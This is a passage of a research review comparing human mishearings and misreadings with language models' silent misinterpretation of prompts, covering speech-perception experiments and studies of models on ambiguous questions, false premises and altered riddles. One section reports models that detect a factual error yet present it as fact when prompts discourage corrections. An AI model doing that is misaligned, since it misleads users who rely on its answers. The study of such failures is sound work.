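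Plausibility also depends on the listener. Connor points out that many mondegreens come from children trying to make sense of adult language. As a child, Wright heard the psalm's line about goodness and mercy as "the good Mrs Murphy will follow me all the days of my life". This is absurd to an adult who knows the psalm, but it may seem plausible to a child who knows several women called "Mrs" and has no idea how mercy could follow anybody.

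Children also learn early that prayers and ballads contain strange statements. Gibson and colleagues found that readers interpreted sentences more literally after reading many implausible ones, and a child in church may be in a similar position. If almost anything might be the next line, the child has no strong prior for any one reading and relies on the sound. The noisy-channel account can explain absurd mondegreens this way, but only if researchers measure beforehand what the listener expected. Pinker's student was surprised by the lyric, and so was evidently not expecting absurdity.

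### Whether knowledge changes hearing or only the guess afterwards

Pinker adds that even when speech is hard to hear, it is not clear whether knowledge alters perception or just lets people guess intelligently afterward. The telephone test cannot answer this, because the friend hears separate, clearly spoken words. Stevens (2000), in *Recognition of continuous speech requires top-down processing*, argues that the difference between separate words and running speech matters. In running speech, speakers often change the sounds near word boundaries, following rules that vary by language, and listeners have to apply those rules as they identify the words. Isolated words do not usually change in this way, so people could recognize them from the bottom up. Wright's mishearing involved such a change, the missing h in "laid 'im on". But pronunciation rules are knowledge that Pinker allows listeners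 to use. Stevens therefore gives a reason to doubt the telephone test as a model of ordinary listening, but no reason to think that listeners rely on plausibility instead.

The best-known evidence that people hear speech sounds that are missing comes from *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (Warren, 1970). Warren recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city" and replaced the first s of "legislatures", along with the edges of the neighboring sounds, with a cough of the same length. Of 20 students, 19 reported that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. None could place the cough correctly, and half put it outside the word. Colleagues who knew about the cut heard the missing s as distinctly as the sounds that were there.

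When Warren left the gap silent, listeners noticed it. Silence, unlike a cough, could not have covered up an s. *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect* (2026) notes that researchers often treat phonemic restoration as a special case of a more general illusion, in which a sound seems to continue behind an interruption.

The students could fill the gap in "legislatures" from their vocabulary alone, since no other sound in that position makes an English word. Plausibility mattered more in an unpublished study by G. Sherman, which Warren describes. A short cough came just before "-ite", which could be the end of "kite", "bite" or "fight". When the rest of the sentence suggested something that snarling dogs do, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight". Warren and Obusek report in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations* that listeners use the words after a gap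 as well as the words before it. Some of the filling in must therefore happen late, so it could involve the intelligent guessing that Pinker describes.

Asking people what they heard cannot separate the two possibilities, because a confident guess and a real perception lead to the same answer. The psychologist Arthur Samuel found a way around this in 1981. In some recordings he laid noise over a speech sound, and in others he replaced the sound with noise. Listeners then judged whether each word was intact. If they really hear the missing sound, they will have trouble telling the two versions apart. If context only makes them readier to answer "intact", they will give that answer more often to both versions but still hear a difference. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying judgments made under uncertainty, measures the ability to tell them apart as:

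d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of noise-covered words that a listener calls intact, F is the share of noise-replaced words that the listener calls intact, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A listener who calls 84% of noise-covered words and 50% of noise-replaced words intact has a d′ of about 1. A listener who calls 98% and 84% of them intact also has a d′ of about 1, but is more inclined to answer "intact".

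Samuel found that listeners were worse at telling intact words from altered ones (a lower d′) when the words were real than when they were invented, so knowing a word does seem to change how it sounds. Sentences that made a word predictable made listeners more likely to call it intact, but no worse at telling the two versions apart. This result is consistent with Pinker's view. He never denied that vocabulary shapes hearing, but he doubted that meaning and general plausibility do, and in Samuel's data these affected listeners' judgment instead.

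Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler went further than Pinker. In *Merging information in speech recognition* (2000), they argued that even knowledge of words need not affect the analysis of sound. They opposed models such as TRACE, a computer simulation in which a word that is becoming active strengthens the speech sounds it contains. In their view, this feedback does not help recognition and can hinder it. In Merge, their alternative, information flows only forward. Listeners combine their knowledge of words with evidence from the sound at a later stage, when they decide which speech sounds were present.

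The two sides still disagree. *Contra assertions, feedback improves word recognition* argues that feedback, combined with competition among candidates, strengthens patterns that form words more than it strengthens noise. Norris and McQueen (2025), in *Why might there be lexical-prelexical feedback in speech recognition?*, reply that feedback can improve TRACE only because TRACE, unlike a Bayesian model, is not already optimal. They accept that feedback probably helps listeners learn over time, but see no good evidence that it helps them recognize a word as they hear it.

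One experiment tests indirectly whether word knowledge affects an early stage of hearing. Listeners are more likely to hear a sound halfway between t and k as a k after an s, and as a t after "sh", because they compensate for the way neighboring sounds blend in the mouth. If the last sound of "Christmas" is itself halfway between s and "sh", and the next word could be "tapes" or "capes", knowing the word "Christmas" may push listeners toward "capes". That would be evidence of an early effect, because a late guess about how "Christmas" ends should not change the next consonant. Luthra, Crinnion and colleagues (2024), in *Do They Know It's Christmash?*, describe strong, replicated evidence for this effect. Norris and McQueen maintain that there are other explanations for the data their opponents cite as evidence of feedback from word knowledge to early hearing.

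*Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* (Leonard, Baud and colleagues, 2016) adds evidence about timing from patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain so that doctors could locate their seizures. The patients heard recordings in which noise replaced a speech sound and either of two words would fit, such as "faster" and "factor". The same recording sounded like one word on some trials and like the other on the rest. About 150 milliseconds after the missing sound should have begun, activity in the auditory cortex already resembled the response to whichever sound the patient reported hearing, which is early for a guess made after hearing the word.

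Activity before the noise, including in the left frontal cortex, also helped to predict which word the patient would report. In the best case, a classifier predicted the word with 92.7% accuracy from activity 130 milliseconds before the noise. Repetition may be part of the explanation, since patients who heard words in isolation reported whichever word of the pair they had heard most recently on about 76% of trials. When the recording contained the real sound, the researchers detected no such early bias, presumably because the sound was a much better guide. This agrees with Pinker's view of clear speech.

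Leonard and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with theories that restoration happens entirely in a later decision, but they could not tell whether the early activity was a prediction or a random fluctuation, or whether it concerned words or meanings. In a few cases, patients restored the sound with little sign of this activity. Putting the words in sentences did not systematically change how the auditory cortex filled in the sound. *Distinct neural encoding of glimpsed and masked speech in multitalker situations*, a 2023 study of listeners following one voice among several, also leaves open whether the brain recovers masked speech by local repair or with help from higher levels.

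For mondegreens, the kind of knowledge matters more than the stage at which it acts. Both camps agree that knowing words affects what people report, and the noisy-channel account is compatible with either view. The recordings and the "Christmas" experiment make it hard to argue that people only guess afterwards. But they mostly show the influence of familiar or recently heard words, and a listener influenced in this way can still report an implausible phrase such as "a happy enchilada".

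### Keeping the sound and keeping the sense

If Pinker is right, mondegreens and language models' errors are opposite kinds of mistake. "Lead us not into Penn Station" keeps most of the sound of the line but loses its sense. A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash gives sensible advice about a trip of 50 meters, but misses the words that made this trip different. Models that supplied a trick for the cowboy who rides out on Monday kept the sense of a famous riddle but missed the one word that had changed. Their answers are coherent, but they fit a familiar text rather than the user's. Someone who saw only the chatbot's answer would find nothing odd in it, whereas anyone who overheard a person singing about Penn Station in the Lord's Prayer would find that odd.

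When chatbots misread a prompt, they stay on its subject but tend to read it as something more commonplace. A researcher who generalized from Pinker's mondegreens would therefore wrongly predict answers about strange subjects whose names happen to resemble the user's words.

Some errors fall between these extremes. When GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth" for "Annathon", or DragonDictate printed "were" for "worm", the new word resembled the original and was also more common. People may well make many errors like this when they listen to songs. Nobody would notice them because they make sense, so Pinker's examples cannot show how rare they are.

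For errors that keep the sense, Gibson and colleagues' readers are a closer human parallel than Wright mishearing her ballad. When they repaired the sentence about the candle, they kept a sensible meaning but not the exact wording. Pinker's argument is about how listeners find words in a stream of sound, so it does not apply to these readers. Even if expectation has little to do with mondegreens, it could still explain why a model passes over a word in a prompt. In that case, we would predict the model's error from how readers repair sentences.

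## The view that models notice unclear input and answer anyway

The noisy-channel account and Pinker's objection to it both concern how a person arrives at a wrong reading. A third view places the model's error later, when it responds. On this view, the model detects that the input is unclear but answers anyway, because its training rewarded answering over asking questions. Silent resolution would then be less like Wright hearing "Lady Mondegreen", since she had no doubt about what she heard, and more like a shop assistant handing something over without being sure what the customer asked for.

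"Notice" can mean here that something in a model's output or internal activity distinguishes unclear input from clear input, whether or not the model is aware of it. But a model that can classify questions as ambiguous when asked may not do so while answering them, and the view is right only if it does both. Supporting the view also requires evidence that training causes the model to leave this information out of its answer.

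### Flagging ambiguity on request

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) is the main study behind this view. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions that annotators have labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. Of the 1,000, 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. They asked each model to answer the questions and, in a separate prompt, to say whether each question was ambiguous.

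Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer the same questions, the models answered between 86% and 99.5% of them, and seven of the ten answered more than 95%. No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9%, and most did so on less than 1%.

Most of the models also flagged many questions that the annotators considered clear, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4o flagged 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and 61.9% of the unambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 69.7% and 68.2%, so it barely distinguished between them. The measure d′, which Samuel used to separate hearing a sound from being inclined to report it, is useful here too. The published rates give a d′ of about 0.55 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 flagged only 15.0% of the ambiguous questions and 5.9% of the clear ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.53.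 The two models were therefore almost equally good at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, although GPT-4o called questions ambiguous far more often. None of the ten models reached a d′ of 0.65.

Some of the false alarms may be justified. Annotators can overlook a reading, and the prompt counted a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of most short questions. Because that definition is so broad, flagging a question is weak evidence that the model found the particular ambiguity the annotators had in mind. The annotators had also rewritten each ambiguous question as several specific ones, and GPT-4o still flagged 65.4% of the rewrites. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues describe earlier attempts to detect ambiguity by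 prompting as largely equivalent to random guessing.

The study shows that these models rarely asked for clarification, but it overstates, by an unknown amount, how often they chose an interpretation without telling the user. Another model sorted the replies by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A reply that began "In the 1982 film" would therefore count as an answer, even though the user could see from it which film the model had picked.

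Asking a model whether a question is unclear may also cause the noticing that the test is meant to measure. If someone had asked Wright as a child whether the line about Lady Mondegreen could be some other words, she might well have thought of some, but that would not show that she had doubted the line all along. Likewise, a model that flags a question as unclear when asked to check may never have represented a second reading when its task was to answer.

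Su and Cardie's own results give some reason to suspect this. In half of the tests, they added Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. A passage about one Annie doesn't show which Annie the user meant, yet GPT-4o now flagged only 62.4% of the ambiguous questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of clarifying questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated relevant text as a sign that the question was answerable. If so, the models were detecting at least partly something other than ambiguity.

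### Questions that have no right answer

In April 2025, people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, would explain idioms that users had just made up. The best-known was "You can't lick a badger twice", explained in the summary as a warning that you can't trick the same person a second time. This is an extreme case of a model supplying a reading, because there was no intended meaning to recover. The explanation was a reasonable guess at what the phrase would mean if anybody used it, but the summary left out the fact that it wasn't an existing idiom.

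Examples like this can't show whether the system had detected anything wrong. The phrase may have been close enough to a familiar proverb about being fooled twice, which would fit the noisy-channel account, or the system may have given a meaning because the user asked for one, which would fit the third view. To choose between them, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity before it answers.

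Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, did this for questions that formal rules make unanswerable. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero, but models sometimes answer 0. Du and Hu paired impossible questions in mathematics and programming with similar ones that have answers. They recorded each model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it has computed by the end of the prompt, before it generated a single word. After filtering out the main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another, they took the difference between the two averages:

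d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖

Here μ_U is the average state for unanswerable questions, μ_A is the average for answerable ones, and dividing by the length leaves only a direction, d. The more closely a new question's state points along d, the more it resembles the unanswerable ones. Across 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, this score ranked a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

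When Du and Hu added the direction to a model's internal state during text generation, the model more often acknowledged that something was wrong with the question. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. In the clearest cases, the change was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than with a random direction. The models therefore contained usable information that they often failed to use. This is better evidence for the third view than Su and Cardie's, because Du and Hu did not ask the models to look for a problem.

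However, this evidence concerns a special kind of input, since Du and Hu restrict their main claims to formal impossibility. The question "Who played Annie?" omits a date but breaks no rule of arithmetic or grammar. A model could have a reliable signal for division by zero without having one for a missing date.

### False claims that models let pass

Requests that contain a false statement, rather than unclear wording, allow a cleaner test of whether models withhold what they know. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests for *Knowing but Not Correcting*, each containing a factual error. One was about the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, but the car launched in 2012. They presented each request on its own and then inside a longer prompt with a stated purpose, a required format and an instruction to stick to the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date in the short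 version. When the longer prompt included a literature review as the purpose and an instruction to cover only what the user had outlined, the model described the 2008 launch as fact.

All eight models did this to some degree. Among the errors a model corrected in isolation, the share it let pass in a longer prompt ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1. Four models exceeded 80%.

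The researchers calculated these rates generously, trying up to ten versions of the longer prompt for each error and counting the correction as suppressed if the model went along with the error even once. In a separate test of the prompt's components, with all of them present, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of the errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%.

In the same test, saying who the user was and what the text was for raised acceptance of the errors by an average of only 0.4 percentage points across six models. A mild instruction to add nothing extra raised it by 10.1 points. In prompts with a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the errors when no such instruction was present and 90.0% when the prompt told it to state the claim as fact without caveats. Much of the effect therefore comes from models following instructions that more or less forbid corrections. This fits the idea that models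 detect errors without reporting them, but the result is a poor guide to ordinary silent resolution, where nobody has told the assistant to leave out corrections.

Chen and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal processing of 134 errors that it corrected in the short prompt but accepted in the long one. The hidden states at the words of the false claim were nearly identical in the two conditions (cosine similarity above 0.99), and the model's surprise at those words was closely correlated (r = 0.96). The researchers conclude that the model registered the error both times and that the longer prompt changed only the response.

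The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's design mostly guarantees it. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so later text can't change its internal state at the claim, and in these prompts the instructions about format and comments came after the claim. Surprise is also an imprecise sign of falsehood, since a true but unusual statement would be surprising too.

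An intervention gives firmer evidence. The researchers used 30 other pairs of prompts to calculate the average difference between the model's internal state when it was about to correct an error and when it was about to accept one. Adding this difference during generation raised the share of corrected errors from 0% to 58.2%. In a smaller trial on 20 requests, adding it produced corrections in half of the cases, compared with a tenth for a random direction. The model could evidently still use its knowledge in the longer prompt. However, the adjustment also reduced the model's accuracy on a general reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%, so its effect was not limited to error correction.

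### Whether uncertainty rises with ambiguity

If a model represents two readings while it answers, we might expect its uncertainty to rise. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 matched sets of questions. In each set, one version had a single correct answer, another had several acceptable answers, and a third left out something essential, for instance by replacing "the Jammu region" with "that region". The three models, which had 8 to 14 billion parameters, overwhelmingly picked an interpretation of the incomplete questions and answered it.

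Common measures of uncertainty often missed the problem. Some use the probability that the model assigned to its answer, while others have the model answer several times and check whether the answers agree. Both kinds work fairly well when the only uncertainty is whether the model has learned a fact. But if a model interprets an incomplete question the same way every time, its answers will agree and may have high probabilities, so the question can look easy. A request for any animal that lives in the desert causes the opposite error. If there are N equally good answers, an ideal model gives each a probability of 1/N, so it looks unsure even though it has interpreted the request correctly.

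Asking the model to state its confidence worked better for incomplete questions, and it was the best method for the largest of the three models. This matches what Su and Cardie found. The information appears when someone asks for it and is much harder to find in the answer itself.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why probabilities alone can't settle the matter. They split a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

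CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The true distribution of answers is p*, and the model's is p. H(p*) measures how spread out the true answers are, and KL(p* ‖ p) measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. If both are correct and equally common, KL(p* ‖ p) is zero. If only one is correct, the same probabilities reflect ignorance. Nothing in p distinguishes the two cases. When Tomov and colleagues tested existing measures on questions with several correct answers, performance fell close to chance. They excluded questions that a clarification could resolve, so their experiment bears on unclear requests only indirectly, but the argument about p applies to those too.

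A model that always follows the likelier of two readings will look consistent even when the two are almost equally likely. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the model noticed that the input was unclear, and none of this shows that models fail to notice.

### Agents that give no sign of noticing

More recent work on longer tasks is harder to reconcile with the third view. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, programs that plan searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. Wen and colleagues first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their queries when a report missed the point. The researchers usually added a limit on the topic, a technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in existing tests and gave the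 edited questions to three agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4.

Between 47% and 97% of runs, depending on the agent, the test and the missing detail, contained no acknowledgment in either the final report or the recorded reasoning that something was missing. The GPT-5.4 agent asked for clarification most often, in 18.1% of runs on questions that had lost all three kinds of detail. When a question had lost only its limits on the topic, the same agent asked in at most 1.7% of runs.

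In one example, the full question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of tonsils was removed, one agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before. But their search terms came less often from the user's question and more often from neither the question nor anything the agents had read. Wen and colleagues interpret this as reliance on what the agents learned in training, which the noisy-channel account would call the prior.

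An agent could in principle detect an omission without showing it in its reasoning, as Du and Hu's models did with impossible questions. But anyone who claims that these agents noticed the omission now has to find a signal that they did, and flagging it when asked is not enough evidence.

A model may sometimes miss an ambiguity because it can supply only one of the answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the readings a question allows from those a particular model can answer. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only the later film has no second answer to leave out when it names Johansson. Tang and colleagues estimate which answers a model can supply by having it list candidates, write a more specific question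 for each, and answer those questions afresh. They count only the answers it reaches again. On AmbigQA, larger models could supply more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of all of them.

This is the closest a model gets to having a mondegreen. A child who doesn't know the word "hallowed" can't hesitate between it and "Harold". The comparison isn't perfect, since a model might know that there are two films without knowing who voiced the snake in one of them, and Tang and colleagues' measure would miss that. Still, when a model misreads a prompt and doesn't ask about it, the cause can as easily be ignorance as habit.

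### What training can explain

Su and Cardie blame the rewards used in training. After learning to predict text, most assistants are trained further to produce replies that people rate highly. If raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, a model will learn to answer even when it has detected ambiguity. This explanation is plausible, but Su and Cardie argue for it without testing it. A proper test would train copies of one model with different rewards for asking and check separately whether their ability to detect ambiguity stayed the same.

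Du and Hu compared their direction for impossible questions with a direction that earlier research had found in models' internal states, which governs refusals of harmful requests. If models used the same mechanism for both, the directions would line up and their cosine would be close to 1. The average was 0.087, which makes them almost perpendicular. In six comparisons between a model and the version of it that existed before training as an assistant, this separation was already largely present in the earlier version. The later training may never have built a connection between recognizing an impossible question and declining to answer it, and apparently didn't break an existing one.

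Training could also explain the problem without supporting the third view. Wen and colleagues point out that developers typically train and test research agents on complete questions. An agent that has rarely encountered an incomplete question may not have learned to detect omissions, let alone ask about them.

Models can be taught to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when asking is worthwhile. Given a mix of vague and complete instructions, it asked about 85.6% of the vague ones and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. The third view depends on whether the training released an ability the agent already had or taught it to detect vagueness in the first place, and success rates can't distinguish between the two.

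### When guessing is the better choice

A model that notices an ambiguity and answers anyway may be doing the right thing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. These details often are obvious, and an assistant that asked about every one would be very annoying to use.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and Q the cost of a question. If a question would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

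(1 − p) × W > Q

Suppose, for illustration, that replying to a clarifying question takes the user 10 seconds. If a wrong answer about Annie wastes 20 seconds, the assistant should ask only when its best guess is less than 50% likely to be right. If the wrong answer is a research report that wastes half an hour, it should ask unless it is more than 99.4% sure. By this reasoning, rarely asking is much easier to justify for the chatbots answering trivia than for the research agents.

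Asking the user questions does not always lead to better answers. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a simulated user who had one reading in mind and revealed it only if the model asked a relevant question or got the answer wrong. On AmbigQA questions, GPT-5.4 by default generally answered at once and made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. When told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, it made only 0.28, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The model repeated itself, asked about things the user didn't care about, and gave slightly fewer correct answers (59.8%, down from 63.5%). Asking helped more when the task was to draw a chart from a table, where only a limited number of things can be unclear. Those conversations grew only from 1.8 turns to 2.3, and the share with no wrong assumptions or wasted questions rose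 from 19.9% to 29.6%.

On AmbigQA, only 31.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations went that smoothly without special instructions. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 test cases, one for each reading, and counted them all equally, so a model that always chose the most popular reading could be right the first time in at most 31% of them. Real users presumably mean the popular reading far more often than that. The experiment shows what happens to people who mean something unusual, but doesn't measure how often a best guess would satisfy everyone else.

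Developers' published guidelines also allow models to guess. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a document describing how its models should behave, ask them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question, and often to attempt an answer while stating what they have assumed. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for the most plausible interpretation of a request and for a clarifying question when the request is genuinely ambiguous. This trade-off supports both policies, but it doesn't justify leaving an assumption unstated. Adding "assuming you mean the 1982 film" takes the user about a second to read and makes a wrong guess easy to spot.

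Stating an assumption doesn't correct a bad guess. In three of Wen and colleagues' four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that gave no sign of noticing the omission, probably because agents tended to notice the more serious omissions, which were also the hardest to guess.

Even where the third view is right, it explains why the model doesn't ask but doesn't predict which reading the model will choose. Dutta and colleagues examined the wrong assumptions and found a recurring pattern they call the "default entity trap", in which the model chooses the reading that is dominant worldwide, such as the American version of a program over the British one or a film over a radio play. A strong prior would produce this pattern. The view also explains little about the car wash question or the altered riddles, because their wording has no ambiguity for the model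 to notice.

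## Whether familiar patterns pull models away from the words given

Altered riddles are a good test of the noisy-channel account's first prediction, that a wrong reading will be close in form to the input but more expected. An altered riddle differs from a well-known one by only a few words, so researchers know the tempting wrong reading before any model answers. The wording is also complete and clear, so the model doesn't have to guess at missing or unclear words.

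### Riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a twin for each, changing a few words so that the literal answer became correct. The cowboy who rides out on Monday, and so needs no horse named Friday, comes from one of these twins. In another riddle, six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the twin, only five people take eggs, so one is left over.

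Nine models received all 60 problems ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, with a request for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the twins. In 90.8% of their errors on the twins, they used wordplay or some other trick when the literal answer would have been enough.

The account predicts errors in this direction, but it specifically predicts the answer to the original riddle, while the figure includes tricks of any kind. Scoring was also difficult because a trick can still work in a twin. For example, a cowboy who leaves on Monday could own a horse named Friday. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per problem, but in their main results they also accepted other answers that made sense. The models did much worse on the twins under either rule.

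None of the responses used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly adapted, solving 96.0% of the originals and 86.0% of the twins. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 97.7% to 34.6%.

### The effect of knowing a riddle by heart

The researchers tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo.

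The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve its twin. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the twin. For a model with a 50% chance of solving the twin, that increase would lower the chance to about 43%.

The noisy-channel account can explain this, because a riddle that a model has memorized has a high prior. But a model that recognized the riddle and gave its stored answer would show the same pattern. The test measures how strongly the model expects the riddle's wording, and a riddle with familiar wording usually has a familiar answer too.

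Memorization also leaves much unexplained. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, but their scores on the twins were more than 50 points apart. Perhaps Gemini had the same expectations but gave more weight to the altered words, which would correspond to a stricter noise model in the formula. It may also have been better at checking whether a remembered answer fitted the question.

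### Why people made the opposite mistake

Fascendini and colleagues also tested 100 adults, who wrote their answers on paper with no time limit. Each person tried three originals and three twins. They solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the twins, whereas the models did better on the originals. Both people and models adjusted to the wording, but people adjusted more. The share of people's answers that used a trick fell from 63.3% on the originals to 11.6% on the twins, while the models' share fell from 82.7% to 49.7%.

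The researchers conclude that people respond to a problem's content and models to its appearance. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models knew many of the riddles and the people apparently did not. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, which removed only 8 of the 600, so the remaining participants had no memory of the original to mislead them. Someone who had told the cowboy joke for years might well say "the horse is called Friday" before noticing that the day had changed.

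Fascendini and colleagues' participants also worked through six problems in a row, so anyone who had just seen a trivially easy one had reason to expect another. The models saw each problem on its own. Gibson and colleagues' readers interpreted sentences more literally when they saw more implausible ones, and something similar may have helped the participants here.

People overlook altered words when they know the original fact. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. When asked which comic strip features Snoopy, a black and white cat, many people answer without noticing that Snoopy is a dog. They are more likely to object if the question calls Snoopy a mouse.

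In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave an early 2023 version of ChatGPT questions of this kind and told it to answer "wrong" if it detected an error. It objected to only 13% of questions with a closely related substitute and 17% of those with a more distant one. This difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers removed examples that had appeared in the original psychology papers. The low rates are more informative than the difference, since they show that ChatGPT let most of the false descriptions pass despite the instruction.

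So the riddle experiment does not show that people are immune to familiar patterns. A better comparison would first have people memorize the original riddles, then give them the twins.

### Logic puzzles with a changed condition

Riddles often depend on wordplay, but models make similar errors on puzzles that depend on logic. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, with numbers or conditions changed so that the usual answer is wrong. The eleven models tested were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 59.7%, and GPT-4o scored 29.5%.

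Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasons at length before it answers. It solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. The advantage was smaller in two similar comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% against 48.3% for the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4% against 46.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these pairs, the weaker model solved 18 and 25 variants, respectively, that the stronger one missed. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect.

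The scores may understate what the models can do, because the researchers marked any answer that differed in meaning from their own as wrong. In one variant, a man gets soaked in heavy rain while his dog crosses a river without wetting any fur, and the accepted answer is that the dog is bald. A model that gave a different explanation would get no credit, even if it had read every word correctly.

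### Sentences with no stored answer

Implausible sentences avoid one difficulty with riddles. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" is not famous and has no standard answer for a model to remember. If a model takes it to mean that the daughter received the candle, the more likely cause is a general expectation about what mothers do with candles.

Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT 20 sentences based on Gibson and colleagues' experiment, running each one 1,000 times. The December 2022 version chose the sensible but non-literal reading 92% of the time when a word seemed to be missing, as in the example above, and 56% of the time when a word seemed to have been added, as in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Human readers also chose the non-literal reading more often when a word seemed to be missing. ChatGPT's results still showed this difference when Cai and colleagues dropped the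 examples that appeared in the published human study, so it was probably not just repeating what it had read about the experiment.

Vicuna, a smaller open model, gave non-literal readings 54% and 47% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also answered 37% of the questions about sensible sentences incorrectly, which suggests that it often failed to understand the sentence or the question. If so, its non-literal readings are weak evidence that familiar patterns pulled it away from the words.

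More recent models can usually read sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" literally, at least when they have nothing else to do. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* therefore tested seven models with arithmetic mixed into the sentences, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In one condition, the model had to solve the arithmetic and answer a question about the sentence. In another, it could ignore the arithmetic, and in a third, it saw only the sentence.

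The text is equally cluttered whether models must solve the sums or ignore them, so comparing the two conditions shows the effect of solving them. In four of the six sentence types, GPT-4o lost more accuracy on implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a statistically detectable shift in the same direction, but they stayed close to 100% correct throughout. For GPT-4.1 and three open models, the clutter alone lowered accuracy on implausible sentences, and solving the sums generally made little further difference. The researchers could not explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved so differently.

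The errors also fit the prediction about form. GPT-4o often misread sentences like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", which becomes the sensible "The bartender blended the cocktail" if the reader ignores "was" and "by". The three OpenAI models that shifted also had trouble with "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which makes sense if the reader ignores "to". In both cases, the wrong reading keeps the main words in the same order and drops one or two grammatical words.

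Part of the effect may come from a bias toward answering "yes". The models made more errors when the correct answer was "no", such as when they were asked whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. But GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also shifted toward plausible readings when the correct answer was "yes", so this bias can't fully explain the effect.

The researchers gave people the same task with only the easiest sums. They recruited 33 people and analyzed the 14 who met the standards also applied to the models. With the sentence alone, people answered correctly 95% of the time for plausible sentences and 92% for implausible ones. When they also had to do the sums, these figures fell to 82% and 75%. The gap grew from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, the same direction as for GPT-4o, but the group was too small for a statistical test.

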